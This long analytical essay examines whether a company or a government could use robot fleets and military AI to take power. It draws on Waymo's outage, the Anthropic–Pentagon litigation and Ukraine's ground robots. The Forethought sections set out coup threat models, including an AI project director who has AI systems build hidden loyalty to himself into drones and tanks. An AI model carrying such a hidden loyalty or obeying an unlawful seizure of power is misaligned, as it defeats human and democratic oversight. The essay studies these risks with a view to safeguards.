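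A fleet also depends on infrastructure that belongs to other people. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, blocked many junctions. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person at a control centre. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up. The cars got past more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but Brooks concludes that Waymo didn't have enough people on duty to handle the rest. An adversary could try to cause the same problem deliberately. Jamming already cuts operators off from their machines on the battlefield, and Stanford University warns that networked swarms are vulnerable to cyberattack.

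The same power cut also gives reason to worry. Unarmed cars obstructed a large city because of a staffing problem, though nobody intended it. An owner who wanted to close the roads could presumably do it more thoroughly.

Their main reply is that a state may have too little warning. A satellite can photograph a factory roof, but a government also has to know what the factory is making. In Forethought's coup story, the state learns about the drones only when they attack. A government might also hesitate to shut a site it had correctly identified if the same company's batteries and data centres kept hospitals and banks running. Being able to reach a site therefore helps a state only if it knows what is there and is willing to act.

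### Who can switch the robots off

A manufacturer doesn't necessarily control the robots that its customers keep. Brooks founded Robust AI, which makes mobile robots for warehouses and factories. He says that the company doesn't operate them remotely or communicate with them, although it receives reports from some. Other customers insist on an air gap, so their robots have no connection to an outside network. Anyone in the building can take hold of a robot and redirect it. If every maker worked this way, a maker with a million robots in customers' warehouses couldn't command them.

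Even connected robots usually have a physical override. Industrial and warehouse robots have a large red button that cuts power to the motors, as safety standards require. If the button works through wiring rather than software, no update can disable it. Humanoids are harder to stop safely because a balancing robot that loses power may fall on someone. Brooks notes that humanoid companies were still struggling with this at the end of 2025.

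But an owner can also keep the robots. Waymo houses its own taxis, and during the San Francisco power cut it instructed them all to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Afterwards it announced updates for the whole fleet. No customer could have refused, because passengers only pay for rides. Tesla would likewise keep the robots in its Optimus Academy. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its vehicles, which gives public authorities some control, but only one car at a time.

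Customers who do hold the robots have to notice that something is wrong and reach the stop button. If a maker remotely changed its robots' behaviour at three in the morning, most of the buttons would have nobody near them. The change would not reach robots on an air-gapped network, which would continue their normal work.

### Rivals with fleets of their own

An owner with a huge fleet might still be weak if his competitors and the state had fleets too. The political scientist Michael Horowitz considered this possibility, without predicting it, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He suggested that because private companies drive so much of AI's development, its military uses could spread rapidly, leaving whoever developed them first with only a limited advantage.

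Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced AI within months, and that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They conclude that governments can't keep dangerous AI out of circulation for long, but this also implies that one company would struggle to keep a decisive AI to itself. States are also trying to keep up. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has ordered faster and riskier purchasing to create an "AI-first" force, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

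A lead of a few months might be enough, though, if the owner could use it before anyone else understood what he had. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that new military technologies have typically let small groups overpower larger ones, citing the battle of Agincourt. The new part of his argument is that this could happen quickly and inside one country.

A rival can also copy a model much faster than it can copy a factory. If a company had AI six months ahead of everyone else's and enough robot factories to produce a million machines a year, its competitors could match the software within six months but would still need years to build the factories. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate covers only the software. A state could close the gap by seizing the company's plants, but only if it could reach them in time.

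States may also buy their robots from the companies they would need to resist. Palladium's *War by Other Means* argues that military power increasingly comes from private enterprise, and that governments' reliance on these firms gives the firms leverage. It cites Ukraine's and Russia's efforts to keep their access to Starlink. An army that buys robots from several makers can keep operating if it loses one supplier, but an army that buys them all from the company it fears could not count on them against that company.

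### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known argument is that powerful technologies take decades to change an economy, however fast the inventions come. Narayanan (2026) restated it in *What will be left for us to work on?* at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July. He separates four phases: better AI methods, products built on them, early adoption, and finally a reorganisation of work around the new products. In his example of the last phase, factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. It took 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever it was needed, which let them rearrange the whole factory around an assembly line. He thinks the equivalent phase for AI has barely started.

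Poor reliability is one reason for the delay. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that scores 70 per cent might do the same seven tasks in ten correctly every time, or it might fail unpredictably at any task, and ordinary benchmarks don't measure the difference. For now, he says, an AI agent can have at most two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and operating where mistakes have serious consequences. He was talking about software, but a robot that could switch from warehouse work to a coup would need all three.

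In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) expects hardware to spread even more slowly than software, because each new machine needs materials, a supply chain and support. In 1987 he saw his first talk about a self-driving car on a motorway. Nearly forty years later, Waymo, the US leader, has licences for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. He says each technology that reshaped the world economy took more than 50 years of large-scale use to do so. If robots follow that pattern, legislatures and armies will have decades to respond.

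In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a limit to their argument, which is that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A company that builds robots for its own use still has to make them reliable, but it can also skip much of the wait for adoption because it doesn't have to persuade thousands of cautious customers.

Musk's SpaceX has already scaled up complex hardware quickly by being its own customer. Its Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when Brooks made his first predictions in January 2018, and 582 times by January 2026, a growth rate of 38 per cent a year. Brooks admits that he didn't foresee this, and it is the clearest surprise on his scorecard. SpaceX itself was the customer for about half of those launches, many of them carrying Starlink satellites. Even at that growth rate, a fleet of 20,000 robots would take about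 twelve years to reach a million.

Time to respond also helps a state only if its institutions use it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an American government hampered by vetoes and procedures that have built up over decades, and they call its record on preparing for AI risks underwhelming. Scharre thinks the United States and China are competing mainly over whose organisations can adopt AI, not over who spends more. A company could be ahead of its own government in adopting AI.

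### If robots and AI get much better

None of this means that a private robot army will never be possible. Brooks's table lists dexterous robot hands as generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040, with "I hope" next to the later date. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, he expects plenty of humanoid robots within fifteen years, though he thinks they will look quite different from today's. Narayanan says his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. He doubts that such AI would transform the economy at once, because many obstacles lie outside the laboratory, but he says the gradual future he hopes for is not guaranteed.

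If robots get good hands and a full day's battery life, and AI outperforms human experts, most of the objections about dexterity and training disappear. The owner would still lack weapons and ammunition, but robots that can do any factory job could make them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of extinction risks, that blocking one step in a pathway doesn't rule out other routes. Likewise, a rule that kept weapons off delivery robots wouldn't stop a factory from making drones.

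Slow adoption would also give less protection, especially against an owner who builds for himself. The need for reliability would remain, but that is a technical problem that better AI might solve. The state could no longer count on decades of warning, although mines, power stations and factories would still take some time to build.

The argument about rivals would still hold if everyone's robots and AI improved together, but it fails if one company gets far ahead, which is the situation Davidson worries about. The gap between companies therefore matters more than the quality of the best robots. A world with excellent robots and five competing makers might be safer from a private coup than one with mediocre robots and a single maker.

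Whether customers keep control of their robots depends on how the robots are designed. A maker can't send new orders to a robot that has no outside connection, however capable the robot is. A very capable robot could keep people away from its stop button, but only if it had a reason to, and in an air-gapped robot that reason would have to be present when it left the factory.

Dependence on fixed sites is the most lasting limit on a private owner. Better robots will still need electricity, spare parts and factories, all of which will still be inside some country's borders. But the state could lose the ability to seize them. A fleet able to defend its own factories might hold out until its stocks ran out, while a government that acted early might need only a court order and a few police officers.

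## The case that governments are the greater danger

A government that can seize a private robot fleet can also use it, and a head of state already has the weapons, chain of command and legal authority that a company would lack. People who worry most about governments therefore expect a president or a general to command the first large robotic force, and companies to supply it.

Forethought only partly supports this case, because it counts the leaders of AI companies among the biggest risks, alongside heads of state and military officials. But most of the ways it describes to stage a coup with military AI use the state's own machines. In the simplest, the machines obey a leader who orders the coup, so no hacking or hidden code is needed.

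### Machines that obey one person

Anyone who stages a military coup today has to persuade soldiers to take part. Forethought argues that mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. A president who ordered troops to close the legislature would depend on every officer down the chain, and any of them could refuse. If robots that obeyed only the president replaced the troops, the president could carry out the order without anyone else's cooperation.

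Military robots could end up obeying a head of state's illegal orders without anyone planning a coup. Heads of state often formally head the military, so they have a legitimate reason to ask that its robots follow their orders. In one of Forethought's examples, a military rushes to buy robots that replace soldiers because of tension with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some situations.

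It is hard to build a robot that refuses orders at the right moments. Forethought said in 2025 that military AI systems only followed instructions, and that their human operators were responsible for staying within the law. A robot with no operator would have to judge for itself, and sometimes it would have to disobey a commander who insisted that an order was legal. Armies have an understandable reason not to want this, since a robot that wrongly refused an order in a war could get people killed. A leader with good AI advisers could also word an illegal order to look legal.

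A leader attempting a coup wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way. Soldiers would be more willing to stand aside for a sitting president than for a company, since many would assume, at least for the first few hours, that robots acting on presidential orders were acting lawfully.

Forethought also describes a slower route that needs no combat robots. A leader fills government offices with loyal AI systems and uses them for surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents. Strikes and civil disobedience lose much of their force if machines can do the strikers' work. A government that could keep ports and power stations running with ordinary civilian robots could outlast a general strike.

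Forethought accepted in 2025 that military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for a hacker to use them to stage a coup. A leader who wanted to use them openly would have faced the same limit. The argument is about what armies might buy, so it matters who sells to them and on what terms.

### Companies as suppliers and partners

Anduril, an American company that makes autonomous drones, missiles and battlefield software, is probably the clearest example of a robotic arms supplier. In March 2026 it won a US Army deal worth up to $20 billion over ten years (Garfinkle, 2026, *Inside Anduril*). It expects revenue of $4.3 billion this year and relies on a handful of contracts to reach that figure. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told employees, "We have just outrageously concentrated business." A company that depends on so few contracts can't easily refuse its main customer.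 Tesla could refuse more easily, because it sells mostly to drivers and power companies.

A company and a government might also work together because both would gain. The government would get machines and AI it can't build itself, and the company would get money, legal protection and perhaps less scrutiny. Together they would have the factories, the weapons and the authority to use them, a combination that neither a company nor most governments could assemble alone.

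*The rise of the military-technology complex*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2026, describes how close the US military and technology firms have become. It covers nine AI firms that do defence work or own a large stake in a firm that does. The Defense Department earmarked more than $5.8 billion for them in the last fiscal year. Their spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade. People also move between technology firms and the Army. An under secretary of the Army came from Anduril, and the Army has sworn in four technology executives, including the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, as officers in a new innovation corps.

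The Pentagon increasingly buys through "other transaction" agreements, which exempt it from the standard contracting rules. It signed about 1,700 in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, with the 2024 agreements worth $18 billion. Frank Kendall, a former head of Pentagon purchasing, encouraged their use in some cases but also called them a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. Congress receives a yearly list of the agreements, but the public doesn't. If an agreement for robot guards specified whose orders the robots must follow, voters might never see that clause.

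These figures are evidence of influence. The Bulletin doesn't claim that anyone plans to seize power, and it notes that the AI firms spend far less on politics than the five largest defence contractors, which have had close ties to the Pentagon for decades without any attempt at a coup. But the weapons those contractors sell need soldiers to operate them.

Employee protests against tech companies' work with the military have had little lasting effect. In 2018 thousands of Google workers protested against Project Maven, a programme that used AI to analyse military video, and Google didn't renew its contract. Palantir, Anduril, Amazon and Anthropic carried on with the work, and Maven is now permanent. In 2025 Google dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons. In spring 2026 Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceX and others signed agreements to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, and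 little is public about the terms.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic took part in Maven too, but early in 2026 it became the best-known case of an AI company refusing the US military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human control.

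In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. The department maintained that no vendor should be able to veto an army's lawful operations. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" clause.

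On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th. If Anthropic refused, the department would cut it off from the government and its partners and declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on military systems. It might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

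Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In early March the department formally applied the label under two laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other before the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

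Anthropic won the California case. In March Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures, writing that if the department was worried about its chain of command it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The government's only rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models, and argued only that it couldn't trust Anthropic. The ruling permanently blocked the designation but left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means, according to MeriTalk.

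The government won in Washington. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and allowed by contract. The majority held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though it didn't doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

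The department can therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case.

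### Which side could coerce the other

The government could hurt Anthropic much faster than Anthropic could defend itself. The government-wide ban came three days after the meeting with Hegseth. Anthropic needed six months to win a final judgment in one court, and after eight months it was still losing in the other. It told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

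Anthropic had very little power over the department in return. Its limits existed only in a contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. It also couldn't see directly how the department used Claude. It could only decline to sign new terms, and Hegseth pointed out that other vendors had never raised such concerns.

But the government didn't get what it originally wanted, because Anthropic kept both restrictions. Hegseth had raised the possibility of forcing the company to supply Claude but excluded it instead, which is a weaker form of coercion. Even exclusion was awkward, since the department wanted Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it. If no other company had offered a comparable model, the ban would have hurt the department far more.

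A robot manufacturer would have more leverage than Anthropic if it could switch off the army's robots with a remote update. The army would have good reason to fear it, and the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would probably let the department exclude it. The same reasoning creates a problem for people who want machines to refuse a coup. Forethought recommends that AI companies put limits on misuse into their government contracts and enforce them technically, because a leader can't remove such limits alone. Under the September ruling, a supplier might be labelled a supply chain risk for doing this.

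The dispute is only one case, under one administration, over a software contract. It shows that a government can punish a company that refuses to help it, but not that the company could have stopped the government from building autonomous weapons with someone else's AI.

### Many owners and no master switch

People who fear the state most conclude that private ownership spread over many firms is itself a protection. A president who wanted to misuse robots would have to win over or coerce several owners, and any of them could refuse or warn the public. Forethought similarly recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers and avoid merging AI development into a single national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

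The paper illustrates the danger of a merged project with a story set in 2030. For national security, the US government puts all its advanced AI work under one director, who gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them build a hidden loyalty to himself into everything they design. When the military deploys the resulting drones and tanks, he uses them to surround the White House.

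Spreading ownership protects people from a government only if the owners would refuse its demands. Project Maven continued after Google left it, and Hegseth could threaten to drop Anthropic because he had other suppliers. If ten companies make suitable robots and nine of them refuse to build machines that obey a president unconditionally, the tenth gets the contract. One argument for keeping all the companies fairly small is that the tenth then couldn't build enough robots to equip a whole army. Ten suppliers that all use the same AI model would also offer less protection than they appear to.

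The same fear underlies an objection to regulating private fleets. Suppose a law required every robot maker to give the government a master switch that could stop any robot in the country. The government could use it to stop a company that turned its fleet against the state. But a president who was seizing power could also use it to immobilise the robots of a hostile city or a newspaper's printing plant. If the switch could also send new instructions, the president would have a larger fleet than any private owner. Someone planning a coup would then need to control only one office, rather than secure the cooperation of, say, ten companies.

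Licences carry a milder version of this risk. An official who can withdraw a company's permission to operate can threaten to do so for reasons unrelated to safety. The worry is not just hypothetical, since Lin found in the Anthropic dispute that the government had used a national security power to punish a critic. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain about where they stand.

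This is a good argument against some controls, but it doesn't count equally against all of them. It is strongest against controls that a single official can use in secret and without a judge's approval. Requiring robots to have a manual stop button gives the government no new power over them, and neither does requiring companies to publish how many robots they can update remotely. A limit on how many military robots one person may command would restrict the state itself.

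### Voters and courts

The main reply is that a state answers to voters and courts, and a private owner doesn't. Americans can vote out a president who misuses robots, but they have no vote on who runs SpaceX, where even the other shareholders can't outvote Musk. The Pentagon similarly argued against Anthropic that an elected government should decide what its army may do. Even people who agree with Anthropic's two limits may not want private executives to set the rules of war, because the next executive might choose worse limits or none.

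The public can also see less of what a company does than of what a government does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that companies may use their most advanced AI only internally, which could let them build up power undetected until it disrupts democratic institutions. It also says that very little is publicly known about how companies use AI internally. By contrast, a legislature has to approve a military budget, and inspectors can examine how the money is spent. Congress gets a list even of the Pentagon's lightly supervised agreements.

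The Anthropic case partly supports this reply, because a judge ruled against the president and the defence secretary. But the D.C. Circuit was reluctant to intervene during a war, and a crisis is also when Forethought expects governments to rush robots into service with too few safeguards. Courts also took months to decide a contract dispute, so they may be too slow to stop a coup that could be over in days.

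The reply also depends on somebody carrying out what voters and courts decide. A president who loses an election leaves office partly because soldiers, police officers and civil servants stop obeying. If most of those people had been replaced by machines that kept obeying the president, the election result would be much harder to enforce. The state's accountability is therefore a good reason to trust it more than a private owner now, but a weaker reason to let it automate its forces without limits. It is hardly a reason for either in countries without free elections or independent courts.

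Governments and companies can also act together. Stix and colleagues note that AI companies might merge with government projects or come under partial state control, and that many of the same dangers would remain. A president allied with the owner of the country's largest robot fleet could use both the authority of elected office and the secrecy of a private firm, and the owner would keep the robots even if voters removed the president.

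## Whether robots can do the work of soldiers, and how many can be built

A company or a president planning a coup with robots would need machines that can do at least part of a soldier's job. The best evidence of what robots can do comes from the war in Ukraine, where both armies send them across ground that people can no longer cross safely. Soldiers haul, build, guard and fight, but so far robots have done far more hauling than anything else.

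### Hauling and building

Ukraine's uncrewed ground vehicles completed a record 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times January's 7,511, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The counts in 24 Kanal's *Украинские военные установили рекорд по применению НРК* (2026) rise every month and total about 171,000 for the ten months. But the Defence Ministry describes all of October's missions as logistics or evacuation, according to Infobae's *Los drones terrestres ucranianos cumplieron en octubre 31.398 misiones en la guerra* (2026), so the total is poor evidence about combat. Units also earn points for each confirmed mission and spend them on new equipment, so they have a reason to make trips that could have waited.

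Robots took over supply and evacuation work near the front because first-person-view drones have made the last few kilometres too dangerous for trucks. A pilot steers these drones through an onboard camera, often into a target. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade delivered 30 tons of supplies by ground robot in January 2025, and that a year later it delivered 300 tons in a month. The brigade says that robots now carry out all its evacuations of wounded and dead soldiers. In one Ukrainian rescue, a soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots were lost trying to reach him before a seventh travelled 64 kilometres and brought him back alive.

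Armies can accept losses like that because the machines are cheap and nobody is on board. The head of the robot maker Tencore said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day. At that rate, a brigade loses 730 to 1,825 a year. The Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* reports that Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 ground robots to the front in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024. The 2025 deliveries would replace a year's losses for only eight to twenty such brigades. A private owner who had to fight for more than a few days would therefore need working factories as well as a large stock of robots.

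Figures for Russian losses are less reliable. Vivdych (2026) points out in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that Ukraine claims more than 4,000 hits this year, but its General Staff counts only 3,213 since 2022. Some of the robots hit may have survived, which could explain the difference, but both counts come from Russia's enemy. The Modern War Institute gives the popular figure that robots have reduced Ukrainian casualties by up to 30 per cent, but Bidochko traces it to a 2024 General Staff model of what systematic use could achieve.

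In military engineering, ground robots lay and clear mines, put obstacles in place and carry explosives into enemy trenches. A Ukrainian mine-clearing robot called Zmiy costs about $20,000 and can clear 7,000 square metres a day, roughly a football pitch. These jobs are useful, but they involve repeating one action. People still do the repairs, and Ukrainian brigades keep workshops of ten to twelve engineers close to the front to make spare parts, change radio frequencies and fix damage from mud and mines. The forces that worry Forethought would also need machines that can build weapons in a factory, and the war in Ukraine provides almost no evidence on whether robots can do that.

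### Guarding

In late 2025, a Ukrainian ground robot with a machine gun reportedly held a front-line position for 45 days with no soldiers beside it. The operator fired the gun by remote control. According to Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, the robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, which works out to about 22 service visits. BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (2026) identifies it as a Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle whose software can pick out soldiers more than 600 metres away.

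This is probably the most relevant achievement for an owner who wants to hold a few buildings, since a robot that can cover a trench can presumably cover a corridor or a gate. But a front line is simpler in one respect, because the operator can treat nearly anyone approaching from the other side as an enemy. A guard at a power station has to tell staff from intruders, and police have to search and arrest people without killing them. A machine gun on tracks can keep people out of a street, but it can't do most police work there.

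### Fighting

Ground robots seldom fight, but they have won some fights. In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, combat makes up 2 per cent of their tasks, and hauling and evacuation about 95 per cent. *These terrifying robots could be the future of war* (Noone, 2026) describes how operators used three aerial drones and two ground robots with machine guns to kill a five-man Russian squad that had slipped behind Ukrainian lines. The 3rd Assault Brigade also claims to have taken a position and prisoners without infantry (Ukrinform, *Ukrainian forces use ground robots to seize enemy position, capture Russian soldiers*). In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed an armed robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it opened fire.

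Most of these stories come from the units themselves, and armies publicize their victories more than their failures. At least one large failure is public, however. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots to attack without any soldiers and that Russian drones defeated them. Axe thinks the defeat won't matter much, because Ukraine has tens of thousands more ground robots on the way and a later attack could succeed. That is a reasonable bet for a country at war, which can try again soon, but someone attempting a coup may get only one attempt.

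Aerial drones do much more of the killing. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the military branch for drones and robots, claimed to have killed or wounded 20,025 Russian soldiers in November 2026, nearly a third of Russia's losses by Ukraine's own count, according to UA.News' *New Record* (2026). Other Ukrainian units fly drones too, so drones' total share is presumably higher. Weather can still interfere with drone attacks. The branch's daily count fell from 688 to 437 when Russia attacked under fog on 13 November, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (2026).

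The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's output at 4.5 million first-person-view drones a year by 2025, or about 12,000 a day. Davidson thought that as few as 10,000 drones might be enough for a coup, which is less than an average day's output. Yet millions of drones have not beaten the Russian army, which expects them and has its own. If 10,000 drones could ever topple a government, they would have to rely mainly on surprise.

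### The people behind the machines

A person drives most of these machines, so they are robots only in a loose sense. Bidochko cites an estimate by the head of Ark Robotics, another manufacturer, that at most 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Most so-called autonomous systems follow a set path or steer around simple obstacles, while operators make the important decisions. Each additional drone generally needs another operator.

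Operators control the robots by radio, satellite link, fibre-optic cable or relay drone. A supply run of 15 to 20 kilometres can take hours, and if the video cuts out, the robot may get stuck in a crater. Even assaults without infantry need many people. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Clears Russian Position Near Kupiansk Using Only Robots* reports that one such assault near Kupiansk killed about ten Russian soldiers. The Ukrainian unit said that dozens of its planners, operators, mechanics and other specialists had supported the robots.

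The need for human operators weakens the argument that an owner with robots no longer depends on many people who might refuse orders. With one operator per robot and three shifts a day, a force of 10,000 robots would need 30,000 operators, any of whom could stop work or call a journalist. If one person could supervise twenty robots, 1,500 operators would be enough. An owner might find 1,500 loyal people, but recruiting 30,000 in secret seems close to impossible.

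The number of robots one person can supervise may matter more than the total number of robots. Ukraine is short of soldiers, so it has strong reasons to increase how many each person can supervise. It is working on navigation without satellite signals and on robots that can continue their task or return when they lose contact. AI in general has improved much faster than battlefield autonomy, so today's ratio of robots to supervisors is weak evidence about the 2030s.

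### Humanoids near the front

Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco start-up, makes a humanoid called the Phantom MK-1 and openly wants to send it to war. It has $24 million in research contracts with the US Army, Navy and Air Force to test humanoids for tasks such as breaching enemy positions, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son*. The military hasn't ordered robot soldiers in quantity. Eric Trump, the president's son, is the company's chief strategy adviser, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called the contracts corrupt.

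In February 2026 Foundation sent two of its Phantom humanoid robots to Ukraine to try out logistics and reconnaissance. They did support tasks, and Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said its robots helped to move larger objects. The Next Web notes that no humanoid had fired a weapon in a conflict. Tangermann (2026) reports in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* that Pathak said the company had rolled out around ten robots, and adds that the Phantom didn't look ready to hold a gun or run into fire on its own. It also needs better hands, a stronger battery and the ability to get up after a fall, according to Gamereactor's *Humanoide Roboter könnten laut Tech-CEO die neue Abschreckung gegen einen Krieg sein*, which draws on a BBC interview.

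Mykhailo Fedorov, who promoted drones in Ukraine's government until President Zelenskyy dismissed him as defence minister in July 2026, has set the boldest deadlines. In September he announced an "Army of Robots" and said he wanted a humanoid to kill an enemy soldier within six months, by March 2027, and robots to carry out a successful assault without infantry within twelve, according to The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches 'Army of Robots' initiative*. 24 Kanal's *Армія роботів* (2026) describes the goals more loosely, as a "confirmed combat result" by a humanoid-like robot and an assault in which robots do the most dangerous part. A humanoid could meet the looser version with far less skill than an infantryman has.

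Fedorov would first have humanoids reload a machine gun, change a battery or install a sensor, according to Mediafax's *Ucraina anunță un nou proiect militar* (2026). Reloading is a useful job to start with, because the robot that held a position for 45 days still needed someone to reload it every other day. A humanoid that could do this would make a gun on tracks much more independent, even if it never fired a shot itself.

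The "Army of Robots" is also a private venture, combining an investment fund with companies and research. Fedorov has named Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, among the first investors in his defence company. But Fedorov plans to test the machines with the Ukrainian military, and he would supply an army, as Anduril does, rather than command one. Soldiers would still have to occupy any ground the robots took.

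China is also working on military humanoids. *Robot Soldiers In The Making?* (Sruti, 2026) reports that China unveiled one in December 2026 for reconnaissance, combat engineering and hazardous work. However, no army has yet shown that it can keep a humanoid working in mud.

### Wheels against legs

Ukraine's experience suggests that legged robots are the wrong choice for most of this work. Parakilas (2026), in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, argues that wheeled and tracked robots are simpler and cheaper than humanoids, keep a lower profile and may survive better. He also lists power supply, communications and electronic warfare as basic obstacles to any long operation with robots, legged or wheeled. Battery life matters especially for a robot that has to balance as well as move.

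The prices support him, since a Phantom costs about $150,000, enough to buy seven Zmiy mine-clearers, and an army that expects to lose several robots a day can't easily afford to lose expensive ones. Published figures for the Phantom's load range from 20 to 36 kilograms, while some of the 3rd Assault Brigade's ground robots can deliver about 200 kilograms in one trip. A standing humanoid is also a taller target than a low tracked vehicle.

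Foundation's co-founder Mike LeBlanc, a former Marine, argues for robots with legs in CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?*. Armies have built their vehicles, tools and weapons for human bodies, and he wants a humanoid to be able to climb into a Humvee, pick up a rifle or stand behind a heavy machine gun. This is a good argument for work inside buildings and vehicles, where wheeled robots can't go. It is weaker for shooting, because Ukraine mounts machine guns on tracked vehicles. LeBlanc says humanoids that maintain aircraft have drawn the most enthusiasm so far.

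A dangerous fleet therefore needn't be humanoid. Someone who tracked only Optimus production could miss a company with 50,000 wheeled delivery robots, which are closer to what armies use. Humanoids could still provide the labor to support an armed fleet of much simpler machines.

### Output and targets

For humanoids, announced targets are far larger than known output. The table keeps the two apart and includes Ukraine's machines for comparison.

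| Machine | Known output | Announced target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla Optimus | No figure released | Lines for 1 million a year in Fremont and 10 million a year in Texas |
| Foundation Phantom | About ten rolled out by September 2026 | 10,000 in 2026 and 50,000 by the end of 2027 |
| Ukrainian ground robots | 2,000 in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025 | 50,000 by the end of 2026 |
| Ukrainian first-person-view drones | 5,000 in 2022 and 4.5 million in 2025 | Capacity to double in 2026 if foreign funding continues |

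Tesla's targets come from Musk. Teslarati's *Tesla Giga Texas to feature massive Optimus V4 production line* quotes him as promising the fastest production ramp of any large, complex product. In July 2026 he said that output would be "extremely slow at first". Both statements could be true, since a factory can start slowly and then grow fast, but we can't infer from a line's planned capacity how many robots it will make in its first years.

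Foundation's targets are hard to take seriously. At $150,000 each, 10,000 Phantoms would cost customers $1.5 billion, and The Next Web reports that the company has raised about $21 million in total. Foundation was seeking another $500 million.
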